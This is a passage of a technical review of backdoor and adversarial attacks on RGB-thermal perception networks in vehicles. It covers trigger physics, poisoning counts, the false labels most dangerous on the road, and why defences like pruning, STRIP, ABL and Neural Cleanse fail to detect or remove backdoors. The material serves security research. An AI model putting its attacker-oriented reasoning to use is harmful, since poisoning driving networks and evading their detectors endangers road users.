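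This matters for the black-and-white thermal grid in Jiao and colleagues' attack. The grid has eight squares along each side and is 45 pixels wide in their digital images, so each square is between five and six pixels wide. At four times the distance, each square would be about 1.4 pixels wide. At eight times, it would be smaller than a pixel, and the grid would blur into grey. A coarse grid is therefore a sensible choice, and an attacker doesn't need a finer one, because they found that it doesn't improve the attack. But even the coarse grid has a limited range, which they haven't measured.

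*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses materials with different emissivities instead of heating, in a test-time attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images. It argues that wind, sunlight and changes in the weather can too easily disrupt temperature-based patterns. If a whole patch warms up, its emission rises everywhere by the same factor, so the relative contrast between two materials stays the same.

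Reflection complicates this. A surface that emits less also reflects more of its surroundings, and the camera receives both:

radiation received ∝ emissivity × T⁴ + (1 − emissivity) × Ts⁴

where Ts is the temperature of the surroundings that the surface reflects. If T and Ts are equal, the sum is T⁴ whatever the emissivity, and the pattern disappears. Huang and colleagues assume that the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings, which they consider typical of driving. A car that has been parked for hours may not be.

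Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that conditions affect how well the attack works. On DroneVehicle, a dataset of aerial images, it succeeded 64% to 82% of the time, depending on the detector. In simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, it succeeded 53.5% to 59% of the time. The success rate of a rival attack, UNIAP, fell further, from 31–47% to 15–21%. The simulated scenes differ from DroneVehicle in other ways besides weather and temperature, so it isn't clear how much these two factors contributed to the drop. The team didn't build the patch or test it with a real camera.

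Such studies are difficult to compare because one group's high success rate may reflect an easier test. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier infrared attacks for inconsistent evaluation and proposes a standard set of measures.

### The colour trigger at night

Darkness may also hide the more important half of a trigger for an RGB-thermal network. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, the colour texture contributed most to planting the backdoor, but a colour camera records little at night, when a vehicle most needs its thermal camera.

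The published results can't show how serious this is, because the trigger is pasted into the image file. At full opacity, a trigger pixel with a brightness of 200 stays at 200 whether the street is sunny or dark, while a printed patch would darken along with the car. The pasted trigger therefore seems to glow in night-time images.

The faint version of the trigger makes the mismatch clearer. At an opacity of 0.1, a trigger pixel of 200 brightens a daytime car pixel of 100 by only a tenth. Over a night-time car pixel of 10, the result is

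0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29

which is almost three times as bright as the car around it. So the digital trigger stands out more in the dark, and a real one would stand out less. Both datasets in the study include scenes with poor light, but *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* gives no separate success rate for them.

Darkness wouldn't always protect the vehicle. Headlamps light the back of a car directly ahead, and in a city, street lamps might make a trigger visible enough to work. Darkness is more likely to hide a trigger on the side of a car crossing an unlit junction, because the trigger may leave the headlamp beam almost as soon as it enters.

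An attacker could instead rely on the thermal trigger alone. This is plausible because Yin and colleagues' detectors learned temperature triggers without colour images. At night, the colour stream might also contain little evidence against a false label. However, a network trained on both triggers may have learned mostly the colour one and respond weakly to the thermal one. An attacker might avoid that by poisoning only the thermal images and the masks. No published study has tried this on RGB-thermal segmentation. It would be worth testing, because a thermal-only backdoor could be more dangerous at night even if it succeeded less often over the whole day.

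A trigger for both cameras would also have to be built as one object, because the colour texture and the thermal grid share the same spot on the car. Anything added to create the temperatures could spoil the colours, and anything added for colour could change the temperatures.

### Someone may remove it first

A colour trigger that a camera can see is usually visible to people too. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that this is a basic weakness of most physical backdoors. The attacker has to put the trigger, such as an odd sticker on a traffic sign, in place before the victim's vehicle arrives, and someone might notice it and remove it first.

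One proposed trigger stays invisible until the attacker shines a light on it. The tests used models that classify traffic signs from ordinary camera images. During the day the trigger worked at one and two metres, but at three and four metres the pattern was no longer clearly visible. At night it still worked at four metres, although success fell as low as 50% at some angles. All the success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests roughly ten trials per condition. The distances are very short for a road, and the attacker has to be there to light the trigger.

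Even so, the result partly answers the objection about darkness, because a colour trigger with its own light source can work better at night than by day. But the light makes the trigger conspicuous during the attack, and lighting a spot on a moving car is harder than lighting a fixed sign. Wu and colleagues didn't test a thermal camera, so there is no reason to expect the same trigger to affect one.

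A disguised pattern would avoid the need for a light, but it may weaken the attack. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* measured this effect for a test-time patch aimed at a detector that uses both kinds of camera. Making the patch look like a natural part of the object's surface lowered its success rate from 53% to 44%. The full method reached 64%, largely by shifting the target's position in the infrared image so that the two images no longer matched. The shift imitates the mismatch that can arise when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. The paper tested the shift only on datasets, and a patch on a car wouldn't normally move the car's thermal image.

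A temperature trigger is hard to notice because people can't see heat. The object that carries it is still visible but could look unremarkable, and a trigger that works only within a temperature band could also stay dormant outside that band. For an attack on a thermal camera alone, weather may be a bigger problem than being noticed. An attack that depends on both cameras is vulnerable to detection as well as weather.

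## What do the datasets and the choice of cars as victims say about the danger on the road?

Experiments on these datasets show that a few dozen altered images can make an RGB-thermal network mislabel a car, but not whether the error would cause a crash. The datasets consist of separate images, while a moving vehicle's cameras record the same car many times before the vehicle has to brake. The danger depends on how long the error lasts, how far away the car is, which false label it gets and what other sensors the vehicle has. Nobody appears to have tested a backdoored RGB-thermal network inside a driving system, even in simulation. Tests of other attacks suggest that fooling the network is often not enough to cause a crash, though attacks designed for the whole driving system can be much more effective.

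### Small datasets from a few places

| Dataset | Image pairs | Scenes | Day / night pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFNet | 1,569 | Tokyo streets | 820 / 749 | 9 classes, every pixel |
| FMB | 1,500 | City roads | Both, no count given | 15 classes, every pixel |
| KP | 950 labelled | Roads | 503 / 447 | 19 classes, every pixel |
| PST900 | 894 | Underground | – | 5 classes, every pixel |
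| LYNRED-MDS | 4,000 | Around Grenoble | Both | 9 classes, boxes only |

The MFNet dataset labels eight classes of object: car, person, bike, curve, car stop, guardrail, colour cone and bump. Everything else, including the road, is unlabelled background. An attacker therefore can't make a model trained on MFNet label a car as road, and the nearest equivalent is to make it label the car as background. Accuracy also varies widely between classes. In the comparison that Li and colleagues compiled for their study of where in the image RGB-thermal networks fail, RTFNet's IoU is 87.4% for cars and zero for guardrails.

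*Multi-interactive Feature Learning and a Full-time Multi-modality Benchmark for Image Fusion* introduced FMB in 2023 and criticised MFNet and PST900 for having few classes, sparse labels and monotonous scenes. A colour camera and a thermal camera on a car roof recorded rain, fog and strong glare as well as ordinary traffic. FMB assigns 98.16% of all pixels to 14 classes, including road, sidewalk and sky, which makes it much better suited to studying false labels. PST900 comes from an underground robotics competition and has no cars, but its classes include backpacks and survivors.

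LYNRED-MDS is the newest of the five datasets. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026, *Descriptor*), some of whom work for the thermal sensor maker Lynred, recorded it on 12 drives, from snowy ski resorts to cities in summer, at temperatures from 3.7 to 30 °C. They kept one frame every three seconds and put each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set, which avoids the near-identical frames that weaken the physical tests of thermal backdoors. But the dataset has boxes around objects instead of pixel labels, so it can't directly replace MFNet or FMB for segmentation.

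A professional labelling company drew those boxes, and an in-house expert checked them. Most of the attack papers consider outside suppliers like this company.

### How many images is 5%?

A 5% poisoning rate amounts to 61 image pairs on FMB and 39 on MFNet. A 1% rate amounts to 12 and 8, few enough for one person to alter by hand.

These counts are right only if the rate is a share of all training pairs, which Jiao and colleagues don't specify. Their procedure can alter only pairs that contain a large enough car, so they may have taken the percentage from that smaller group. If half of FMB's training pairs qualified, a 5% rate would mean altering about 30 pairs, half the number counted here.

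Ordinary training practice can also help the attacker. Li and colleagues add a mirrored copy of every MFNet training pair, which would double the number of poisoned examples but not their share. FMB has no separate validation set, so *MultiTaskVIF* (2025), which presents a method for fusing infrared and visible images, holds back a tenth of FMB's training pairs as one. If 5% of the training pairs were poisoned, about 6 of the 122 held back would have false labels too. A backdoored network would score well on those 6 because it has learned to reproduce such labels.

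It is unclear how these attacks would scale to a commercial system. Teledyne FLIR, a large maker of thermal cameras, says it trained its perception software on millions of annotations, according to FenderBender's *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches New Thermal Longwave Infared Camera at CES* (2026). Five per cent of a million is 50,000, far more than an attacker could alter by hand or expect to go unnoticed. But a backdoor might depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, in which case a larger dataset would offer less protection. Researchers could test this by adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed, but no one seems to have done so for RGB-thermal segmentation.

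### Why cars make convenient victims

Cars are common in driving datasets. The LYNRED training set contains 15,924 of them, more than half of its labelled objects, along with 9,152 people, 304 trains and 244 buses. FLIR ADAS, an older and larger driving set, has 73,623 cars and 50,478 people. Cars are also big enough to carry a trigger without being hidden by it, and driving into one is dangerous.

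Cars are also easy to recognise, which makes an attack on them more convincing. EAEFNet, the network in the RGB-thermal attack, has an IoU on MFNet of 87.6% for cars, 72.6% for people and 14.2% for guardrails. Making a network miss a few more guardrails would prove little if it already misses most of them.

However, cars are a class for which the thermal camera adds relatively little. The FMB paper gives the IoU for segmentation with each type of image alone, in per cent:

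| | Colour only | Thermal only |
|---|---|---|
| Car, MFNet | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| Car, FMB | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Person, MFNet | 54.7 | 67.3 |
| Person, FMB | 46.6 | 63.3 |

Networks segment cars at least as well from the colour image as from the thermal one, but they segment people 13 to 17 points better from the thermal image. An attack on cars is therefore a fairly mild test of whether thermal input can protect a network against a colour trigger, and an attack on pedestrians would be a harder one.

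The choice of false label may be another reason why the colour texture played the dominant role in the RGB-thermal attack. The attack's main target classes were traffic signs and bumps, and the FMB paper lists both among the classes that thermal images do little to reveal. Its scores support this for signs, with 64.0% from colour images and 52.9% from thermal images, but not for bumps, where thermal images do better. A thermal trigger for the sign label may therefore have few features to imitate.

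### Other victims are harder to erase

Zhang and colleagues tested several victim classes in their camera-only attack, BADSEG, each time with road as the false label. The attack success rates on BDD100K were:

| Victim | ASR |
|---|---|
| Car | 94% |
| Bicycle | 80% |
| Bus | 79% |
| Person | 75% |
| Truck | 73% |
| Rider | 41% |
| Motorcycle | 41% |
| Train | 1% |

They attribute the failure on trains to how few trains are in the data. This makes sense, because an attacker can't poison 1,400 images of trains if the dataset doesn't have that many. They also found that success tends to rise with the victim class's similarity to road.

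Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole order. Bicycles have a slightly higher rate than people, yet people outnumber bicycles by five to one in LYNRED's training set and seven to one in FLIR ADAS. Frequency alone could explain that only if BDD100K were very different.

The size of the trigger may matter too. BADSEG makes it an eighth as wide as the object, so a car 160 pixels wide carries a 20-pixel trigger, while a person 24 pixels wide carries a 3-pixel one. The researchers also seem to have reused the trigger settings their search found for cars on the other classes. A separate search for each class might raise the lower figures, so the 41% for riders may not be the most the attack can achieve.

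### Pedestrians

The strongest argument for a thermal camera on a vehicle is that it reveals people in the dark. Arbez and colleagues present pedestrian detection as the purpose of their dataset, and two of the older datasets they compare it with, KAIST and LLVIP, label only people. The RGB-thermal attack, however, targets cars and uses "person" only as a false label for them. The closest result for pedestrians on the road is BADSEG's 75%, from a network without thermal input.

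When a system uses a thermal camera, an attacker might need more poisoned examples to erase pedestrians than to erase cars. Hot weather would weaken this protection because people stand out less when their surroundings approach body temperature. LYNRED's researchers included days at 30 °C for this reason.

Pedestrians are also small. Arbez and colleagues use a standard formula for how tall an object appears:

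height in pixels = focal length × real height × image height in pixels / (distance × sensor height)

One of their cameras has a 14 mm lens and a sensor 8.16 mm high with 480 rows of pixels. In its images, an adult 1.75 metres tall and 50 metres away is 28.8 pixels tall, and covers roughly 200 pixels if the person's outline fills about a quarter of a square of that height. The RGB-thermal attack, with its default trigger, needs an object of more than 4,050 pixels, so the pedestrian would have to be within about 11 metres. With the smallest trigger that Jiao and colleagues tried, 15 pixels wide, the limit would be about 34 metres.

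In an object-level attack, the pedestrian also has to carry the trigger, for instance on a jacket. An attacker who wanted to endanger strangers would more likely use a class-level trigger and leave it beside a crossing. The Influencer attack used this kind of trigger against cars in colour images, but no one has tried it on people in an RGB-thermal network.

### Road, sky, sign or person

The RGB-thermal attack produced each of its false labels at a similar rate, but they would not be equally dangerous. No published experiment has compared them in a driving system, so the differences have to be inferred from how a planner typically uses a label map.

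"Road" is the worst false label for a car in the autonomous vehicle's lane. It removes the reason to brake, and it fits the surroundings, so a check for implausible scenes would probably not catch it. "Bump", the main false label on MFNet, may be nearly as bad, because a driver slows down for a speed bump and then drives over it.

A "sky" label should be easier to catch, since sky doesn't normally appear in the middle of a lane with road on both sides. A planner that drives only on areas labeled road would stop, but one that brakes only for a list of known obstacles might not, because sky isn't on the list.

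A "sign" is at least solid, but signs stand still and are usually beside the road. A planner that assumes this could fail to predict that a car labelled "sign" will pull out. "Person" is probably the least likely label to cause a direct collision, because the vehicle should brake for people at least as readily as for cars. It could still brake unnecessarily or misjudge how the car will move. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in two seconds, while someone walking covers about 3, so a prediction based on the label alone would be far off, although most systems also measure speed.

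The danger also depends on which parts of the car don't receive the false label. The planner may treat these parts as an obstacle and stop if they are still labelled "car" and lie together, but it may discard them as noise if they form a thin outline.

### Would the vehicle actually crash?

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that printed patterns designed to hide stop signs from camera-based detectors never made a simulated vehicle cross the stop line, even though one attack had a success rate of 71% against its detector. The team tested three published attacks in five pairings with detectors. They filmed full-size signs at distances from 45 down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector found them. They then fed those rates into a simulator, where a vehicle with a tracker, a planner and controls approached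 the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

Part of the explanation is that a tracker follows objects from frame to frame and keeps each one for a while after the detector misses it. Wang and colleagues took two tracker settings from other sources. The one from Baidu's Apollo driving software drops an object after 6 missed frames in a row, and the one from a research paper drops it after 40. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a car in 87% of frames, independently each time. The chance of missing it in all of any given 6 frames is 0.87⁶, or about 43%. For 40 frames it is about 0.4%. On a real road, neighbouring frames look alike and misses tend to come together, so the attacker's chances would be better than this.

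The 71% average was also inflated because it included every miss beyond 20 metres as a successful attack, though that detector couldn't find even an untouched stop sign at that range. At the distances that determined whether the vehicle could stop, the attack's success rate was only 33%.

Those distances follow from the vehicle's speed:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Braking hard at 6 metres per second squared, a vehicle takes about 10 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, 15 metres from 30 and 20 metres from 35. An error that begins within that distance matters little, because the vehicle has either started braking or can no longer stop in time. To have much effect, the attack has to begin earlier and last long enough for the tracker to drop the object.

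With the attacks redesigned for this range, the vehicle ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. An earlier paper's T-shirt pattern for hiding pedestrians led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs even before the redesign, and in 82% after it. Tracking therefore does not make vehicles safe.

### The missing distances in the RGB-thermal attack

The RGB-thermal attack may work best at the distances that matter least. With the LYNRED camera described above, a car seen from behind covers more than 4,050 pixels only within about 20 metres. This is a rough estimate for FMB and MFNet, which used cameras with different lenses. If this estimate is close, most of the cars that could carry the default trigger were already within the braking distance of a vehicle travelling at 35 miles per hour.

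At 25 miles per hour, the vehicle would have about 10 metres, or just under a second, between when the car appeared large enough for the backdoor to work and when the vehicle had to brake. At 20 frames per second, that is about 18 frames. A tracker that drops objects after 6 misses could lose the car in that time, but one that waits for 40 could not. The published attack therefore seems more relevant to slow city traffic than to fast roads, unless the backdoor also works on smaller, more distant cars.

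A backdoor might work more consistently than the stop-sign patterns, because poisoned training teaches the network to respond to the trigger, which could make the error steadier from frame to frame. RGB-thermal networks are also already weaker at a distance. When Li and colleagues divided the MFNet images into five rings of equal area, their baseline network scored 55.3% in the centre, where distant road users appear, and 63.9% at the edge. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure attack success rates by distance on continuous video.

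### Later tests in driving systems

Tracking can make an error worse as well as smooth it over. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, warns that an object whose label keeps changing can disrupt a tracker, and that causing this generally takes less precision than making the object vanish. A backdoor that makes a car's label flicker between "car" and "sign" might therefore do some damage even if it never hides the car for long. The review also describes the wider effects of combined attacks on detection, tracking and prediction as underexplored.

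*ControlLoc* (2024) targets the tracker by making it register a false movement of an object. In simulator runs of Baidu Apollo that used measurements from physical tests, the attack caused a collision or a needless emergency stop 81.3% of the time, compared with none without the attack. Making an object seem to move into the vehicle's path worked 91.3% of the time, and making it seem to move out worked 71.3% of the time.

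*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) found a similar difference among vehicles that share sensor data when one of them sends false information. The victim braked needlessly in 9 of 12 simulated runs and braked late in 4 of 10. In the worst case, it was still moving at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a painted pattern made a car appear to drift 0.91 metres towards another vehicle over three frames, and that vehicle braked hard. This was a single illustrated case.

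In these studies, it was easier to make a vehicle stop when nothing was in its way than to make it hit something. The comparable threat for segmentation is a phantom car on an empty road, which BADSEG produced in colour images at a rate of up to 98%. The RGB-thermal attack has only been used to change how real cars are segmented.

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that a backdoor made a real test vehicle hit cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 trials with a visual trigger. The vehicle stopped every time without the trigger. The backdoor was in an AI agent that directs the vehicle, not in a segmentation network, so the result shows that a dormant fault can affect braking, but not how likely a fault in a label map is to do so.

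### Lidar and radar

A car that the network labels as road still reflects laser pulses and radio waves. If the vehicle brakes for any solid object in its path, whatever the label, lidar could prevent the collision. This works only if the lidar can trigger braking independently of the network. BadFusion's camera trigger fooled detectors that combined camera and lidar data and had learned from false labels, even though the lidar data was clean.

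Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching, but radar systems often discount stationary objects because bridges and roadside poles would otherwise cause constant false alarms. Radar is therefore less reliable for a parked or broken-down car than for one in moving traffic, and an attacker can put a trigger on a stationary car much more easily.

### Which vehicles have thermal cameras?

Thermal cameras are already on the road in large numbers, mostly to warn drivers. Teledyne FLIR says it has made more than a million automotive modules for this purpose over twenty years, and that fully autonomous vehicles also use its cameras. If a warning system mislabels a pedestrian, the driver gets no alert but may still see the person.

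Some newer systems act on their own. Raytron, a Chinese manufacturer, says in its press release *Making Night Driving Safer* (2026) that more than 20 vehicle models have its thermal cameras. On one of them, the Zeekr 9X, the camera feeds an automatic emergency braking system. Raytron also lists trucks from Breton, Kargobot and Zhizi, and the robotaxi from the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi.

None of these companies describes using RGB-thermal segmentation, and no production vehicle or robotaxi is publicly known to use it. An emergency braking system needs to detect that someone is in the way, and a bounding box is enough for that. If a vehicle runs a separate detector on its thermal images, the temperature triggers that Yin and colleagues tested in a car park are more relevant than the attack on EAEFNet. DiDi's robotaxi could be different, since Raytron presents its camera as part of a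 system that combines several sensors, but it is unclear from the press release whether one network processes their data together.

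## Do defences borrowed from image classification remove segmentation backdoors?

Defences borrowed from image classification remove some segmentation backdoors from some networks, but none works reliably. Those that weaken a backdoor often ruin the network's accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers designed most of these defences for networks that give a whole image one label, and Abbasi and colleagues warn in their survey that they don't automatically carry over to segmentation.

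Two groups ran the main tests in 2026. In March, Zhang and colleagues published tests of six defences against their own BADSEG attacks and three older attacks. They used the ConvNeXt-T network and the BDD100K driving dataset, probably with a 20% poisoning rate. In October, Brosch and Maag compared four defences with RePAIR, their own method for correcting a backdoored model's output. They used eight attacks on Cityscapes, with a 10% poisoning rate. Both groups tested fine-tuning, pruning and Anti-Backdoor Learning. Both found that pruning doesn't work, but they disagree about the other two.

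### Fine-tuning on clean data

A backdoor consists of learned weights, so further training can in principle overwrite it. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the suspect network on images known to be clean. But clean images don't contain the trigger, so the features that respond to it stay inactive, and training does little to correct the weights that link them to the false label. Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor mostly as a side effect of changing weights that the network also uses for ordinary segmentation.

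Both groups fine-tuned for 10 epochs (passes through the data), using clean images equal to 10% of the training set. That is about 700 images for BDD100K and 300 for Cityscapes. The attack success rates (ASRs) for the four main BADSEG attacks, before and after, were as follows, in per cent:

| Attack | ConvNeXt-T, BDD100K | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to road | 94 → 53 | 95 → 13 | 87 → 86 |
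| Car to person | 94 → 49 | 97 → 82 | 86 → 85 |
| Road to car | 98 → 58 | 97 → 86 | 94 → 90 |
| Sidewalk to road | 93 → 56 | 97 → 98 | 95 → 95 |

In the BADSEG benchmark, fine-tuning on clean data roughly halved the success rates of these four attacks. But with 1% of the data instead of 10%, the car-to-road attack's success rate fell only to 91%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their attacks resist fine-tuning better than older ones, because their success rates after fine-tuning were 10 to 20 points higher than that of Influencer, the strongest older attack. But much of that gap existed before fine-tuning. The car-to-person attack, for example, led Influencer by about 10 points both before and after.

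### Why the fine-tuning results disagree

Fine-tuning left the DeepLabV3+ networks too inaccurate to use in a vehicle. Averaged over the eight attacks, their mIoU on clean images fell from 73% to 38%, and individual networks scored between 16% and 56% afterwards.

The damage also makes the drop in ASR hard to interpret. A network that labels the car as a building instead of road gets a low ASR, even though it still misses the car. The share of attacked pixels that the network labels correctly again would be a better measure, but neither paper reports it.

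SegFormer's clean mIoU, by contrast, fell by less than 3 points, and fine-tuning left its backdoors almost untouched. The same number of epochs evidently changed the other network drastically but SegFormer hardly at all. An obvious possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Brosch and Maag list the amount of clean data and the number of epochs among their fine-tuning settings, but no learning rate. Zhang and colleagues don't describe theirs either. They also give no clean mIoU for their fine-tuned networks, so the fine-tuning that halved their attack success rates might have lowered clean mIoU a little or a lot.

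Fine-tuning strength can't easily explain the whole table. Stronger fine-tuning should weaken all four attacks, yet DeepLabV3+ did better than ConvNeXt-T on one of them and much worse on the other three. Fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor only from the networks it damaged most, but Brosch and Maag report clean mIoU only as an average with a range, so their results can't confirm or rule this out. The datasets, network designs and poisoning rates also differed. Repeating the test on one network and one dataset with several learning rates, and reporting ASR and mIoU together, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

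The effect of fine-tuning also seems to depend on the trigger. Of the five attacks that turn cars into road on DeepLabV3+, fine-tuning cut the ASR of three to between 6% and 13%. The ASR remained at 56% for Influencer with nearest-neighbour injection and 85% for ConSeg, whose trigger is an ordinary object such as a motorcycle. ConSeg's resistance is one of the few findings that two groups share. When Abbasi and colleagues fine-tuned their ConSeg networks with 20% clean data, the ASR stayed above 80%. This is a little surprising, because clean street scenes should include some motorcycles near correctly labelled road users, which should weaken the link between the trigger and the wrong label.

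### Pruning the channels that clean images rarely use

Pruning relies on the idea that a backdoor uses parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images. The developer runs clean images through the network, ranks a layer's channels by activity, and sets the least active ones to zero.

In the BADSEG benchmark, removing 10% of the channels in the final layer lowered the car-to-road ASR from 94.3% to 93.4% and slightly raised the sidewalk-to-road ASR. Brosch and Maag removed the same share and found little change in ASR on SegFormer. On DeepLabV3+, the ASR rose for seven of the eight attacks, by more than 10 points in one case.

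According to Zhang and colleagues, this may be because a segmentation network spreads its response to the trigger over many positions and channels. Another, simpler reason is probably that a backdoor has to produce features that the last layer treats as road to make a car pixel come out as "road". The channels that carry those features are active in almost every street scene, so a method that removes idle channels leaves them in place.

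Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, pruned their thermal car detectors much more heavily than 10% of one layer, removing 20% to 95% of the neurons in four to eight of the deeper layers. They also tried fine-pruning, which follows pruning with fine-tuning on clean data. Both methods weakened the backdoor only by making the detector worse. In their example, the attack still succeeded 63% of the time, while the detection score on clean images fell from 78% to 26% for people and from 82% to 43% for cars.

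### Why detectors miss a change to part of an image

STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix leave the network unchanged and try to recognise images that contain a trigger.

STRIP lays other pictures over the input, semi-transparently, and checks whether the prediction changes. A classifier usually gives a clean picture different labels in different blends, but a strong trigger forces the same label every time. STRIP measures this with entropy, a number for how undecided a prediction is:

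entropy = −(sum over all classes of p × log p)

where p is the probability of each class. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 98–2 prediction has one of about 0.10. Unusually low entropy suggests a trigger.

A segmentation network makes a separate prediction for each pixel, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the entropy at every pixel and combined the results into one score per image. This dilutes the evidence. Suppose the average entropy of a blended clean image is 0.60, and a trigger lowers it to 0.10 on a car that covers 2% of the picture. The image's average becomes

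0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.59

Scores vary among clean images because some streets are more cluttered than others. If these scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, a poisoned image will score lower than a clean one only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If cars cover 10% of the picture and the attack affects all of them, this rises to about 64%.

TeCo corrupts an image in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, and records how severe each corruption has to be before the prediction changes. These severities tend to be similar for a clean image but should vary more for a poisoned one, because a trigger may survive fog but not blur. In the segmentation version, a prediction counts as changed when the new label map overlaps too little with the original. If corruption disables the trigger and a car switches back from "road" to "car",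 this may change too little of the map to count, while ordinary corruption can disturb the labels of poles, fences and distant people all over the image.

Beatrix looks inside the network, at how strongly pairs of features occur together. For features i and j, it computes

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of feature i × feature j

and flags images whose values are unusual for their class. A street scene has no single class, so Zhang and colleagues assigned each image to the class that covers most of it, often road. They also tried a version based on a selected class, such as car.

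Each detector's score is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The TeCo column uses the most sensitive of three thresholds, and the Beatrix column uses the selected class.

| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to road | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Car to person | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
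| Road to car | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sidewalk to road | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| One car to road | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Influencer | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Beatrix did best on sidewalks, which fits the dilution argument because sidewalks cover much more of an image than a typical car does. Most of the other differences are too small to mean much, especially for Beatrix, which was tested on only 100 clean and 100 poisoned images.

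Dilution probably isn't the only problem. Basing the Beatrix score on cars should have concentrated the evidence from the car-to-road attack, but the AUC stayed at 0.50. With STRIP, blending may make the trigger too weak to work. The BADSEG trigger for turning cars into road has an intensity of 0.4, and mixing the image equally with another would halve that.

Even TeCo's 0.61 would be of little use on the road. At that threshold, it detected 38% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 16% of the clean ones. With a camera recording 20 frames per second, that would mean about three false alarms per second. The vehicle would also have to run the network at least 15 extra times per frame. Abbasi and colleagues list delay and false alarms as general drawbacks of detectors that run while a model is in use.

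### Conspicuous triggers are easier to catch

Detectors do better when the trigger looks out of place. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on the discrete cosine transform of images, which separates gradual changes in brightness from abrupt ones. Influencer's trigger, a pasted cartoon, has many abrupt changes, and the classifier recognised the attack's poisoned images with an AUC of 0.97. For ConSeg, the AUC was 0.55, presumably because its trigger, a motorcycle cut from a street photograph, has much the same mix of gradual and abrupt changes as the scene around it.

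They also showed training examples to three AI chatbots and asked whether they looked like part of a backdoor attack. ChatGPT flagged 80% of the Influencer examples, Microsoft Copilot 60% and Google Gemini all of them, but none flagged a ConSeg example. Without results for clean images, it isn't clear how many false alarms the chatbots would raise. Still, this kind of check takes little effort and happens before training, when a developer can delete a suspicious image.

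The evidence on STRIP is less consistent. In Abbasi and colleagues' plots, the entropies of clean and poisoned images are clearly separate for Influencer but almost identical for ConSeg. But in the BADSEG benchmark, STRIP couldn't detect Influencer. The two groups used different networks, datasets and image sizes. They may also have combined the pixel entropies differently, which could matter a great deal if dilution is the main problem.

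### Finding poisoned images by their training loss

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) works during training. Image classification networks tend to learn poisoned examples unusually quickly because the trigger is an easy clue to the label, so the loss on those examples drops early. ABL sets aside the training images with the lowest loss and then trains the network to do worse on them, which should break the link between the trigger and the false label.

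A segmentation loss usually averages over the pixels of an image, so it has the same dilution problem as STRIP. A network might learn the false label on a car almost perfectly while most of the image's loss still comes from trees and kerbs. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the losses of clean and poisoned images, the two largely overlapped.

Influencer's pixel random labelling might make ABL set aside even more of the wrong images. The network can't reliably predict the random labels, so the poisoned images should have a high loss instead of the low loss ABL uses to identify them. On DeepLabV3+, ABL lowered this attack's ASR only from 97% to 95%.

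In the BADSEG benchmark, ABL lowered the car-to-road ASR from 94% to 78% and clean mIoU from 63% to 59%. The sidewalk-to-road ASR stayed at 91%. The black-line attack from 2021 reached only 18% on this network without any defence and 16% with ABL, though Zhang and colleagues cite it when they say that ABL can mitigate simpler attacks.

Brosch and Maag got more extreme results. On DeepLabV3+, ABL cut the ASR of ConSeg and the Object-Free attack to about 1% and that of the BADSEG car-to-road attack to 17%, but the other five attacks stayed above 83%. On SegFormer, it lowered the ASR of every attack, in one case from 86% to 2%. Average clean mIoU again fell sharply, to 41% on DeepLabV3+ and 23% on SegFormer, where segmentation was so poor that a low ASR is little evidence that the network can recognise a car.

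The settings probably explain much of this damage. Brosch and Maag set aside 1% of the training images, about 30, and trained the network for five epochs to do worse on them, with no recovery stage to restore normal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe ABL as retraining the model on the remaining data, which would help explain why their networks lost far less accuracy. A recovery stage might have made Brosch and Maag's results more useful, but it could also have restored some of the backdoors if poisoned images remained in the training set. With a 10% poisoning rate, Cityscapes would have about 300 poisoned images, so setting aside 30 images would remove at most a tenth of them.

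### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger directly. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that class to any image:

minimise over patches: average loss for the chosen class + weight × patch size

In an unpoisoned classifier, every class should need a fairly large patch. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target class, so a much smaller patch is enough. Neural Cleanse then checks for an outlier with an anomaly index:

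anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.48 × median distance from the median)

Suppose five classes need patches of sizes 95, 100, 105, 110 and 30. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. The last class has an index of 70 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 9, well above the usual alarm threshold of 2.

Neural Cleanse did not detect either of the two backdoors in thermal detectors. Yin and colleagues cut the objects out of their thermal images, so that each picture had one label, and ran the method on those pictures. Its anomaly index for "car" was 1.2 for the attack that affects the object carrying the trigger and 1.8 for the attack that affects objects within a certain distance.

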